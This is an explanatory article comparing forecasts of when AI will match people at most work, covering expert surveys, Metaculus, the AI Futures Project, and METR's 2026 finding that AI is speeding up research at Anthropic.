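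AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Staff at the leading laboratories are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts found the researchers through six academic venues where these laboratories now publish less.

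The age of the answers matters more. In December 2024, GPT-5 was still eight months from release. The 2042 median reflects what researchers believed before nearly all the results that now favour machines.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This definition is fairly close to the three-step claim because it leaves out physical work and allows some exceptions.

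The median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 as the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. But these dates assume that it happens before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the chance by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' two figures, or around 2057. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

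Oddly, the panel's date is later than the AI researchers' 2042. The panel's definition is stricter in requiring a single system that beats the 90th percentile, but it doesn't require machines to do every task, do physical work or cost less than people. The panel had also seen another 16 months of progress. But besides AI scientists, it includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress.

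Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates. In late July 2026, the site's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. In early September, a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog gave February 2033. To count, a single system must pass a long conversational test, assemble a model car, and do well on exam and programming questions. A system could do all this and still be worse than people at many other tasks.

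Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median answer is between 2029 and 2031. The sample was small and the standard for AGI was low, since a machine had to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

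The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the earliest dates and revises them the most. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's own median was already 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back three to five years. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

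Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In November METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In response, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the AI Futures Project said that all its forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and that they see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz, a blogger who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

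Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped with AI 2027, expects this later. In *My AI Opinions* he gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

| Forecaster | What machines must do | Condition | Date of answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey | Every task, better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | December 2024 | 2042 |
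| AI Impacts' survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat the 90th percentile in all non-physical occupations | Happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Pass a set of tests, one of them physical | None | July 2026 | October 2032 |
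| Cybernews poll | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | None | October 2026 | 2029–2031 |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 2026 | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project | All AI research | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | All white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

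In this table, only the AI Futures Project's forecasts clearly take account of METR's report, so some other forecasters might now give earlier dates. The project's forecast also depends on the industry not slowing down, and that condition may fail. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they do slow down, the absence of the predicted advances in 2027 won't show that the forecast was wrong.

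### People who expect it soon, and people who don't

Amodei argues mainly from a trend. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI had been improving steadily for a decade and, if this continued, would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He also expected AI to speed up the building of its successors.

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Both companies benefit when investors believe such dates, but their staff have also seen models that outsiders haven't, so it would be a mistake to ignore the dates.

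Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects more to the method than to the date. In 2024 he guessed that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, but he doesn't think language models will get there. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about two million bytes a second arriving through the eyes:

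16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is about as much data as a large language model gets from more text than a person could read in 100,000 years. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next and children born blind learn to reason perfectly well. Still, the comparison is consistent with the mistakes that current models make about positions and directions in pictures.

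Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said models couldn't remember what people taught them and weren't good enough at using computers. While working on self-driving cars at Tesla, he had found that each further "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, took about the same amount of work. An impressive demonstration may therefore be only the first of many equally long steps. Models have become much better at using computers since then, but memory remains a weakness.

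The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called AI 2027 a work of fiction. He thinks language models generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and that making them larger won't fix this. He has bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI won't be able to do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to translate mathematical proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check, and Claude has already done this for Fermat's Last Theorem. Another is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and nothing suggests that a model is close to doing that.

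### Predictions that have come due

The most ambitious predictions from company heads have been inaccurate. In April 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person by the end of 2025, which did not happen. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That may have come true for some teams at Anthropic, but not for programmers in general.

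That same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Claude's part in proving the Riemann Hypothesis is some evidence for that forecast in mathematics. But according to The Indian Express, METR found that people still controlled research at Anthropic and used AI mostly as an assistant.

Forecasters outside the companies have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so about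 84% of the increase expected in eight months had happened in 18 days.

The experts were also divided over mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If a proof by a mathematician and Claude counts as AI solving one, a forecast of 81% gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

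Even people who expected fast progress underestimated how quickly AI would advance in 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Kokotajlo had put the chance of the acceleration in benchmark scores that followed at about 4%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved from 2027 or 2028 to around 2030 and back within 19 months, so another surprising report could easily move them by years.

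### Does AI speed up AI research?

This disagreement probably explains most of the gap between forecasts of 2027 and forecasts of the 2030s or later. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that by October 2026 its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI use caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

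Ten years of progress at the old rate would take 7.7 years at 1.3 times the speed, five years at twice the speed and 3.3 years at three times the speed. It would take much less time if better AI kept raising the speed. Suppose research ran at twice the old speed in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. The first two years would bring six years' worth of progress, and the remaining four would take half of the third year.

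Research might not keep accelerating like this, because some of the work may be hard to speed up. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, and f is the share of research time that AI can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment to finish on scarce chips, then

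overall speed = 1/(f + (1 − f)/12).

If f is 45%, research goes only about twice as fast. Even if AI did the other 55% instantly, research would go at most 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as fast.

People who expect an explosion of progress think AI will also reduce f, for instance by choosing better experiments so that researchers need fewer of them. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress in the following 12 months, but wasn't confident. Alexander thinks nobody knows whether the process will fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

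### What do rising benchmark scores mean?

METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive by comparison.

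The result also depends on which models one includes. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to defend, but outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed much of it from the report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could help others speed up too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about the near future, agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

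### How much is nearly everything?

A forecast can depend heavily on the last few tasks. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected an even chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it could do 99%. Going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. High-level machine intelligence requires 100%, so a single task that is hard to automate could delay it for decades.

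The three-step claim allows a few exceptions, so it could come true long before high-level machine intelligence. The dates in AI Impacts' surveys are therefore probably too late for it, even ignoring how old the surveys are.

Some people also give later dates because they are thinking about what machines will actually do at work, rather than what they will be able to do. Alexander gives only a 50% chance that AI will do even half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. On his figures, ordinary offices in 2040 might still be full of people doing work that machines have been able to do better for years.
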